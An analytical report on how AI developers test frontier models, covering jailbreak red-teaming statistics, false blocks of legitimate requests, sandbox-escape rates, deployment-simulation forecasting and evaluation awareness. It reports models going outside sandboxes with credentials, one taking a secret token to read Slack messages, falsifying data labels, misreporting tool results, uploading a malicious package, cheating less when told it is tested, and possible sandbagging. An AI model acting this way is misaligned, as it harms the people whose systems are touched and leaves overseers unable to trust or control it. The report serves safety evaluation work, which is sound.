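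| Attempts | Chance of a success at 3.77% each | Chance of a success at 0.21% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

If attempts are independent, the improvement raises the number an attacker would need for an even chance of success from 18 to about 330. Even with 99.79% of attempts failing, about 19% of attackers would still succeed within 100 attempts and about 88% within 1,000.

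Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Gray Swan's first attacker made 200 attempts in each of Anthropic's 40 scenarios. At a success rate of 2.05% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 98% of scenarios, or 39 of the 40. The attacker succeeded in only 18, the easier ones, and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 22. For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty can only lower the share of targets where an attack eventually succeeds.

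Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who finds out why one attempt failed can improve the next, so *p* rises as the attempts go on. Once someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, the next person may need only one attempt, however many it took to discover. Detection limits how many attempts an attacker can make, because repeated attempts make it more likely that the company will notice and close the account. The formula is therefore a useful starting point, but evaluators should also run the attempts and count the successes.

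Gray Swan looks for where safeguards fail using a benchmark of attacks from its public competitions. OpenAI reports that, within 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on nearly the same number of attacks from the same competitions. The two companies' attacks and safeguards differed slightly, so the comparison between 8.5% and 1.0% is rough, but the gap probably reflects a real advantage for Fable 5.1.

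### Paying people to break in

For Fable 5, Anthropic designed hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if an attacker could not get Fable 5 to complete one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

Anthropic and Gray Swan then offered rewards for jailbreaks. By 5 June, four days before the release, the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to on the order of 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all of the forbidden tasks. Two attacks succeeded, but only on particular simpler tasks. A private competition received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

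These results are less impressive than they sound. Participants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and only those in the private competition attacked Fable 5 itself. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. A thousand hours over 100,000 attempts averages about half a minute per attempt, so many were probably casual.

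Anthropic's own automated attacker could backtrack and had up to 400 turns per task. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards.

A contractor called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, it found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers produced an exploit by combining Fable 5.1's output with a less capable model's. Anthropic's policy allowed most of the individual requests, and the second model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own. Even so, a test that judges each reply separately can miss what someone builds from several replies.

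OpenAI gave its internal attackers access to Astra's written reasoning and the rules its safeguards follow, which outsiders lack. In one part of this work, which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, the attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private companies also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. These criteria include how much of its ability the model retains, since some jailbreaks make a model less capable.

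### Grading a jailbreak

Some jailbreaks unlock one mildly undesirable answer, while others unlock almost everything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only reach requests that the company blocks as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. With partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the company is also developing a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the level:

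- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The scores add up to a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores.

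The first score depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated 0. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which finding to fix first, but, as with capability thresholds, it can make each new step look minor while all models become more dangerous.

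A dispute over Fable 5 in June showed why a common scale would be useful. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls three days after the launch. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. On that evidence the jailbreak was minor, but general access did not return until 1 July.

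People who publicly claim a jailbreak can also confuse one layer of safeguards with another. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards, according to SecurityWeek. The company added that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

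### What "none found" means

What a finding of no jailbreaks means depends on what testers were looking for. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than having found no jailbreak, or even no universal one. Under the draft scale, a technique that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets the lowest score for how easily attackers could obtain it, so its severity rating could rise once someone publishes it.

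If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. For the 2,000 private submissions on Fable 5, that limit is 0.15%. At that rate, 78% of attackers would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that later attackers are no better than the testers, which is doubtful for a model that criminals and governments want to misuse.

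The effort needed to find the first universal jailbreak is more informative than a success rate. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and says it will update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. This claim is modest but useful because outsiders can test it. However, several days is not long for a well-funded attacker, so the classifiers offer much less protection if the company is slow to notice or respond.

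A "none found" result is strongest when skilled testers had good access, enough time and a reward for succeeding. The bug bounty offered a reward but restricted access. The UK AI Security Institute had skilled testers but little time, and its work was still under way when Fable 5 launched. Neither result would be enough alone, but together they support Anthropic's conclusion that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible, at least for attackers without much time or skill.

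### Blocking legitimate requests

A developer can make its classifiers harder to bypass by widening the safety margin described earlier, but the classifiers then block more legitimate requests. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

SecureBio measured both sides of this trade-off for Astra. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of harmful biology requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 99%. At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 biology requests were harmful, Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than Sol and about 3,700 more harmless ones. The real increase in false blocks may be smaller, because everyday questions are probably less likely to trigger them than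 SecureBio's test questions. But because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of false blocks can affect far more legitimate users than attackers.

Whether a safeguard justifies its false blocks depends on the harm it prevents. Refusing 3,700 biology questions would be worthwhile if it stopped 17 people from making a pathogen, but not if those 17 could get the same answers from a textbook. Evaluators should therefore report both false blocks and successful attacks for the same version of the safeguards.

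False blocks can also interrupt work unrelated to the danger. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some long-running agent tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Access rules can make safeguards less of an obstacle for people who need the blocked abilities. OpenAI tested Astra on writing exploits that prove a software flaw is real, which defenders do to decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. Defenders who have not yet been approved, such as a security engineer at a small hospital, still face the ordinary safeguards.

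## Can tests predict how a model will behave after release?

A test can measure how badly a model behaves in a situation designed to tempt it, or estimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, and the results can differ enormously. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 tasks that it could usually finish only by leaving its sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent works, the model left in 21% of scenarios. In everyday use, Anthropic's monitoring found problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, all aimed at finishing the user's task. The two rates count different things, and neither could have been predicted from the other.

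### How far a model goes when it is stuck

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could not be solved from inside the sandbox. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files outside it.

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it went outside |
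|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

On 1,800 scenarios, these rates come to about 700 scenarios for Mythos 5 and 56 for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only about four scenarios, so the test can't tell them apart. The test does show a large change within one family of models in a few months.

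The test is useful because ordinary work rarely leaves a model with no legitimate way to finish, so a developer would have to watch many real tasks to collect 1,800 such cases. Because these cases are rare, the 3.1% rate does not predict the rate in ordinary use. A company whose agents seldom get stuck, or work in a sandbox without such gaps, should expect a far lower rate.

Even among hard cases, how often a model tries to get around an obstacle depends on the obstacle. OpenAI built two tests of this kind after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. In one, the model runs into a warning or an "access denied" message in a simulated workplace. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other test, an automated reviewer has just refused one of the model's commands. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and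 Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the warnings mostly involved low stakes and that it ran the tests without the product's protections. A reader who saw only the reviewer test might have wrongly concluded that Astra respects restrictions in general.

Hard tests can also give the wrong idea of which problems are common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, with ordinary use of ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. But in ordinary use, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence, with 110.2 cases per 100,000 replies compared with 13.7. On non-violent crime, the model had no failures on the challenging prompts but 11.4 per 100,000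 replies in ordinary use, so no single conversion factor could turn the test scores into the rates in use.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, therefore estimated the rates from real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use, called Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removes everything after it.
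2. The unreleased model, X, writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and counts how often each occurs. These counts are the forecast, and they can inform the decision to release.
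5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to real conversations with X. It checks whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were.

In the paper's notation, X→Y means replies by model X to conversations that began with model Y. For a category of misbehaviour *c*, r_c(X→Y) is the share of those replies that contain it, and is used to forecast r_c(X), the rate once people are using X. For example, the forecast for hateful content, r_c(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2), was 25.1 per 100,000 replies, and r_c(GPT-5.4) turned out to be 39.0.

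The method assumes that people will write much the same things to the new model as they did to the old one. It also replaces only one reply, so it can miss problems that build up as a user and the new model respond to each other. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of what people do with the models.

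They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content or harm to the user, such as hate, help with violent crime and emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. An AI grader labelled each reply.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main forecasts were therefore blind, but they were made after the release. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

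### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding on a release may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. For misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the replay and 7 out of 13 for the challenging prompts, across three releases. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremist content, the replay would have been right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. The replay still did better, and its ability to catch a change that the prompts could not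 detect is a real advantage, but 13 cases are too few to say how much better it is. Across all 20 categories, including those without challenging prompts, the replay got 84% of the larger changes right.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the simplest alternative, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. Some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies, were:

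| Misbehaviour | "No change" forecast | Deployment simulation | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
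| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation was closer than the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across the categories was very slightly worse. The researchers scored each forecast *p* against the *K* cases they found in *N* replies using the formula −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*. A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Common kinds of misbehaviour affect this average most, so the simulation's large error on false statements cancelled out its success on tool results.

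Predicting no change is hard to beat because most rates didn't change much. The simulation was closer than that prediction in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, so a developer would do well to start from the old rates and investigate wherever the simulation differs from them. That would have revealed the tripling in false reports about tools, but not the rise in emotional reliance.

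The simulation also predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did in six of the nine categories where both were available. The evidence for this advantage is modest. With the forecasts from before the release, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clear with the April forecasts, but it shrank when the team corrected an error in how it calculated the challenging-prompt estimates.

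Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates across 60 pairs of category and model. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and last year's rates would capture much of the same pattern, so the correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. Most forecasts fell within two to five times the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to show that a rate is just below a fixed limit.

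### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed conversations with that model, their automated audit found it, so OpenAI could have known before the release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7. Instead it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

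To find out why forecasts fail, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the effect of using conversations that began with an older model. The second is the effect of the replay environment, because both sides use the same model and source of conversations and differ only in the surroundings. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

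With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking (21 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 8). The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a replay environment more easily than they can predict what users will write. Until a later forecast is accurate for a category that involves tools, though, low predicted rates for such categories deserve suspicion.

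Usage also changes. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models, though OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but now think recent ones might have given better forecasts.

Comparing the forecast with the model's behavior after release cannot expose a weak grader. If the grader misses a subtle kind of deception in the simulation, it will also miss it after release, and the forecast will look accurate.

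### Public conversations and coding agents

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to release their chats. Using 100,000 of these conversations per model, the researchers predicted rates that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

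Outside testers usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that may be due to chance. Public data could therefore help an outsider notice a large problem, but they are a poor basis for disputing a developer's exact figure. The public data also come from a period when few people used chatbots as agents.

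Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and programs that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model imitate the tools. This simulator has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

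Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They showed an AI judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI later used this method to compare Astra with Sol before release. It took 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in Codex and had each model write a new final turn. A monitor graded each new turn for misalignment from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol 73, so the company's finding that Astra misbehaved about half as often is based on 107 flags. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is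 probably between 30% and 70%.

Flags at levels 1 and 2 were much more common, on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service without permission and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

OpenAI describes severe misbehaviour as very rare. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks would still produce about 630 severe flags. OpenAI considers the figures most useful for judging risk within the company, because customers use Codex differently.

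### What zero failures can show

Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would mean that a harmful action was part of a broader misaligned plan. When no such flag appears in *n* tests, evaluators can put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the true rate, as they can when *n* jailbreak attempts all fail.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The chance of no failures in *n* independent samples with failure rate *p* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the rule comes from setting that chance to 5%. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. For Astra's 54,218 tasks, the rule gives a limit of 5.5 failures per 100,000 tasks.

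If a test finds no failures in 100,000 samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per 100,000. A service with ten million conversations a day could therefore have up to 300 failures a day. A developer can accept 300 rude replies a day, but even one agent a day wiping a company's backups would be too many. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take 30 million samples without a failure.

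A developer could hardly check that many replies carefully, and the calculation also makes generous assumptions. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles. If new users or tools create situations missing from the old conversations, the limit doesn't apply to those situations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

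Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found a rare failure in Astra by running one scenario many times. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of missing the failure.

Anthropic found even rarer failures when it reviewed its cybersecurity tests this year. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations in three incidents among 141,006 runs. That is about 2 per 100,000, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 6. At that rate, a review of 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of finding no incidents.

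The average also doesn't show how much the incidents depended on test conditions. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left some test systems connected to the internet. Runs without such a connection could not have reached anyone's systems, so the rate among connected runs must have been higher than 2 per 100,000, perhaps much higher. A failure that is rare in testing can become common if the conditions change.

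Evaluators are more likely to find rare failures if they sample more heavily from the tasks where they expect them, and they can then correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks leave it blocked while it has an administrator's password, that it misuses the password in one in 1,000 of those tasks, and that it never does anything similar in other tasks. The overall rate is then one in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would include about 100 of the risky ones and would probably show no failure. If evaluators drew all 10,000 from the risky tasks, they would expect ten failures and could multiply the resulting 0.1% by 1% to get the overall rate. But they would need to know which tasks are risky and how often those tasks occur, and their sample would provide no evidence about the other 99% of tasks.

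Williams and colleagues suggest sampling of this kind for future versions of their method, citing recent work that includes *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025) by Jones, Tong and colleagues and *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (2026) by Angell, Singhal and colleagues. They add that even these approaches would not be enough if a new model's abilities create dangers that old conversations do not bring out.

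An audit for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that they would catch any misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. A misbehaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so on that assumption no unlisted kind was more common than 2.86 per 100,000. The assumption has had only one real test, the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

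### Recognising a test

These calculations all depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual, or may take risks because it believes nothing is real. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately scoring lower on capability tests.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. They also counted how often the model reasoned about how someone would oversee or grade it, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

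| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates for replayed conversations were within 2.6 times those for real ones. The separate copy usually recognised standard tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

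The near-perfect recognition in the first row was measured by asking the model, so it does not show that the model thinks about this while it works. The lower figures for written reasoning may miss recognition that the model never puts into words.

Replaying works less well for agents than for chat. In chat, the model rarely realises it is in a test, which is how The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains the method's realism. In the replayed coding tasks, however, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original coding work, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI also had Sol judge the realism of Astra's simulated runs. Sol took them for the real ones 42.6% of the time, somewhat below the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

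A capability test can also give misleading results if the model recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. Correct answers obtained this way are little evidence of how well the model can find such information.

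Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Test recognition rose further in GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz concludes from this that people should assume future Astra models always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course.

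Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. An AI investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from the company's automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness are linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

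### How much recognition changes behaviour

Readers can't tell from the 43% figure whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing hardly any estimates of either. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know the size of the effect to correct a test result.

Suppose a model cheats on 7% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 34% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 90% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure a cheating rate of 9.7% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%). If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will cheat on about 33% of real tasks, more than three times the measured rate. Recognising tests would not distort the result if the model cheated equally often in both cases.

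*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The model had an opportunity to cheat on the task, and its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when one line was added saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. A model might also treat such a line as a hint to behave well, which is not the same as noticing a test on its own.

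The experiment raises the possibility that Mythos 5.2 stayed inside the weakened sandbox partly because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. But test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement across models. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, 36% and 35%, but went outside the sandbox in 3.3% and 21% of scenarios respectively. The awareness scores come from a different set of transcripts, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

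OpenAI checked more directly whether Astra did better on the replayed coding tasks because it was aware of the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. This makes it less likely that awareness alone explains Astra's better results, though the check would miss any awareness that didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

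Researchers can also weaken the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see what changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less and, in some cases, showed misaligned behaviour more often. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test reminded the model of its ethical principles rather than prompting it to deceive.

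*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports similar experiments on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing such activity made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. A correction estimated for one kind of misbehaviour may therefore be wrong for another.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In the incidents Anthropic found among its cybersecurity runs, the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's investigation found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 worked hard to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software.

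In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Astra often suspected that the targets it attacked were fake. Its attacks would be much less alarming if it attacked only when that suspicion was correct. But a model can mistake a real target for a fake one, as Claude did, so its suspicion does not protect the target's owners.

### Partial remedies

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from its own internal transcripts and adds realistic infrastructure. This removes the most obvious clues that a scenario is a test, such as a company with no history or a dilemma that is too neat. The most dangerous situations are harder to base on real work because few real transcripts contain them. A model that can find inconsistencies in a large codebase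 may also find them in a simulated office.

A more direct approach is to run the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test. If the results hardly differ, the model's awareness of being tested matters less, but if they differ a lot, evaluators should give more weight to the version with fewer clues. OpenAI partly does this by treating a test in which the model reasons about its grading much like one whose answers have leaked into its training data.

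Studying a model's internals can reveal awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention, but the tools are imperfect. Suppressing internal activity may change more than the model's belief that it is in a test, so a rise in misbehaviour does not always show how the model would normally act. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its case on misalignment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

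Monitoring a limited period of real use avoids much of the problem, because the model is doing real work and any belief that it is in a test is part of its real behaviour. But monitors become less informative as models get better at keeping revealing thoughts out of their written reasoning. OpenAI monitors all of its internal use of Astra with tools, and the system alerts staff who can stop a task. Before extending access, a developer can also use a pilot to check the rates predicted by a simulation against what happened.

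A pilot among a developer's own staff mostly covers technical work by people who know the product. It would reveal little about how the model treats a lonely teenager or a fraudster. It is also too small to find a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and any harm the model does during the pilot affects real people.

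## In what order should the steps be run?

A developer should run each test before the first activity that a bad result would rule out. For example, some tests have to come before even a small pilot, because a pilot exposes people to the model. This rule determines most of the order. For the rest, tests that need few resources should come first, because their results show which of the more demanding tests are worth running.

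### The sequence

1. Before training, the developer writes down its threat models and capability thresholds. If it waited, it could choose thresholds to suit a model it already wanted to release. It also secures the systems that will hold the weights, since thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists.
2. During training, evaluators run quick automated tests on snapshots. A sudden jump in the scores warns them to start slower tests early.
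3. Before staff use the model widely, evaluators test its alignment and its most dangerous abilities in a closed environment. The developer holds the model back until it passes.
4. Near the end of training, evaluators try to elicit the most the model can do. Much earlier, further training would soon make their results out of date. Much later, the developer would have no time to build safeguards to match.
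5. When the release candidate and its classifiers are ready, red teamers attack them together, because a jailbreak result applies only to the combination they attacked.
6. Outside testers examine the release candidate, or a late snapshot, while the developer can still act on what they find.
7. The people responsible for the release compare the residual risk with the risk limit.
8. The developer releases the model in stages, beginning with users it knows.
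9. After release, it compares real use with its forecasts and repeats the tests that new tools or further training have made out of date.

Evaluators can also order the tests within full elicitation by cost, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains. They first compare the model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the new model scores higher, they test whether it has the skills that experts believe attackers lack. If it does, they simulate a large part of an attack, for example with an uplift trial on a harmless version of the laboratory work.

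Tests for some dangers can wait longer than tests for others. A criminal with few resources usually needs public access to a model, so tests for that kind of misuse can be run shortly before release. The Forum advises testing earlier for autonomy, deception, and abilities that would be dangerous in the hands of a sophisticated attacker, who might steal the weights during training.

Early tests can indicate a risk, but they cannot show that a model is safe. An early snapshot may fail a benchmark only because it has not yet been fine-tuned to follow the instructions. The Forum also recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores, which may come from a faulty test or from sandbagging.

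Developers sometimes fix their thresholds, test methods and scoring in advance so that nobody can adjust them to get a favorable result. The Forum warns that fixing the methods and scoring is not always wise, because evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only when they run it. A reasonable compromise is to fix the threshold and let evaluators change the test if they publish the reason.

### What can overlap, what to repeat and what to skip

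The model has to be in a secure environment before anyone tests its hacking ability. Once it is, different teams can work at the same time. Experts can probe a helpful-only snapshot for weapons knowledge while engineers train the classifiers and another team tests alignment. The final attack on the safeguards has to come after the safeguards are finished.

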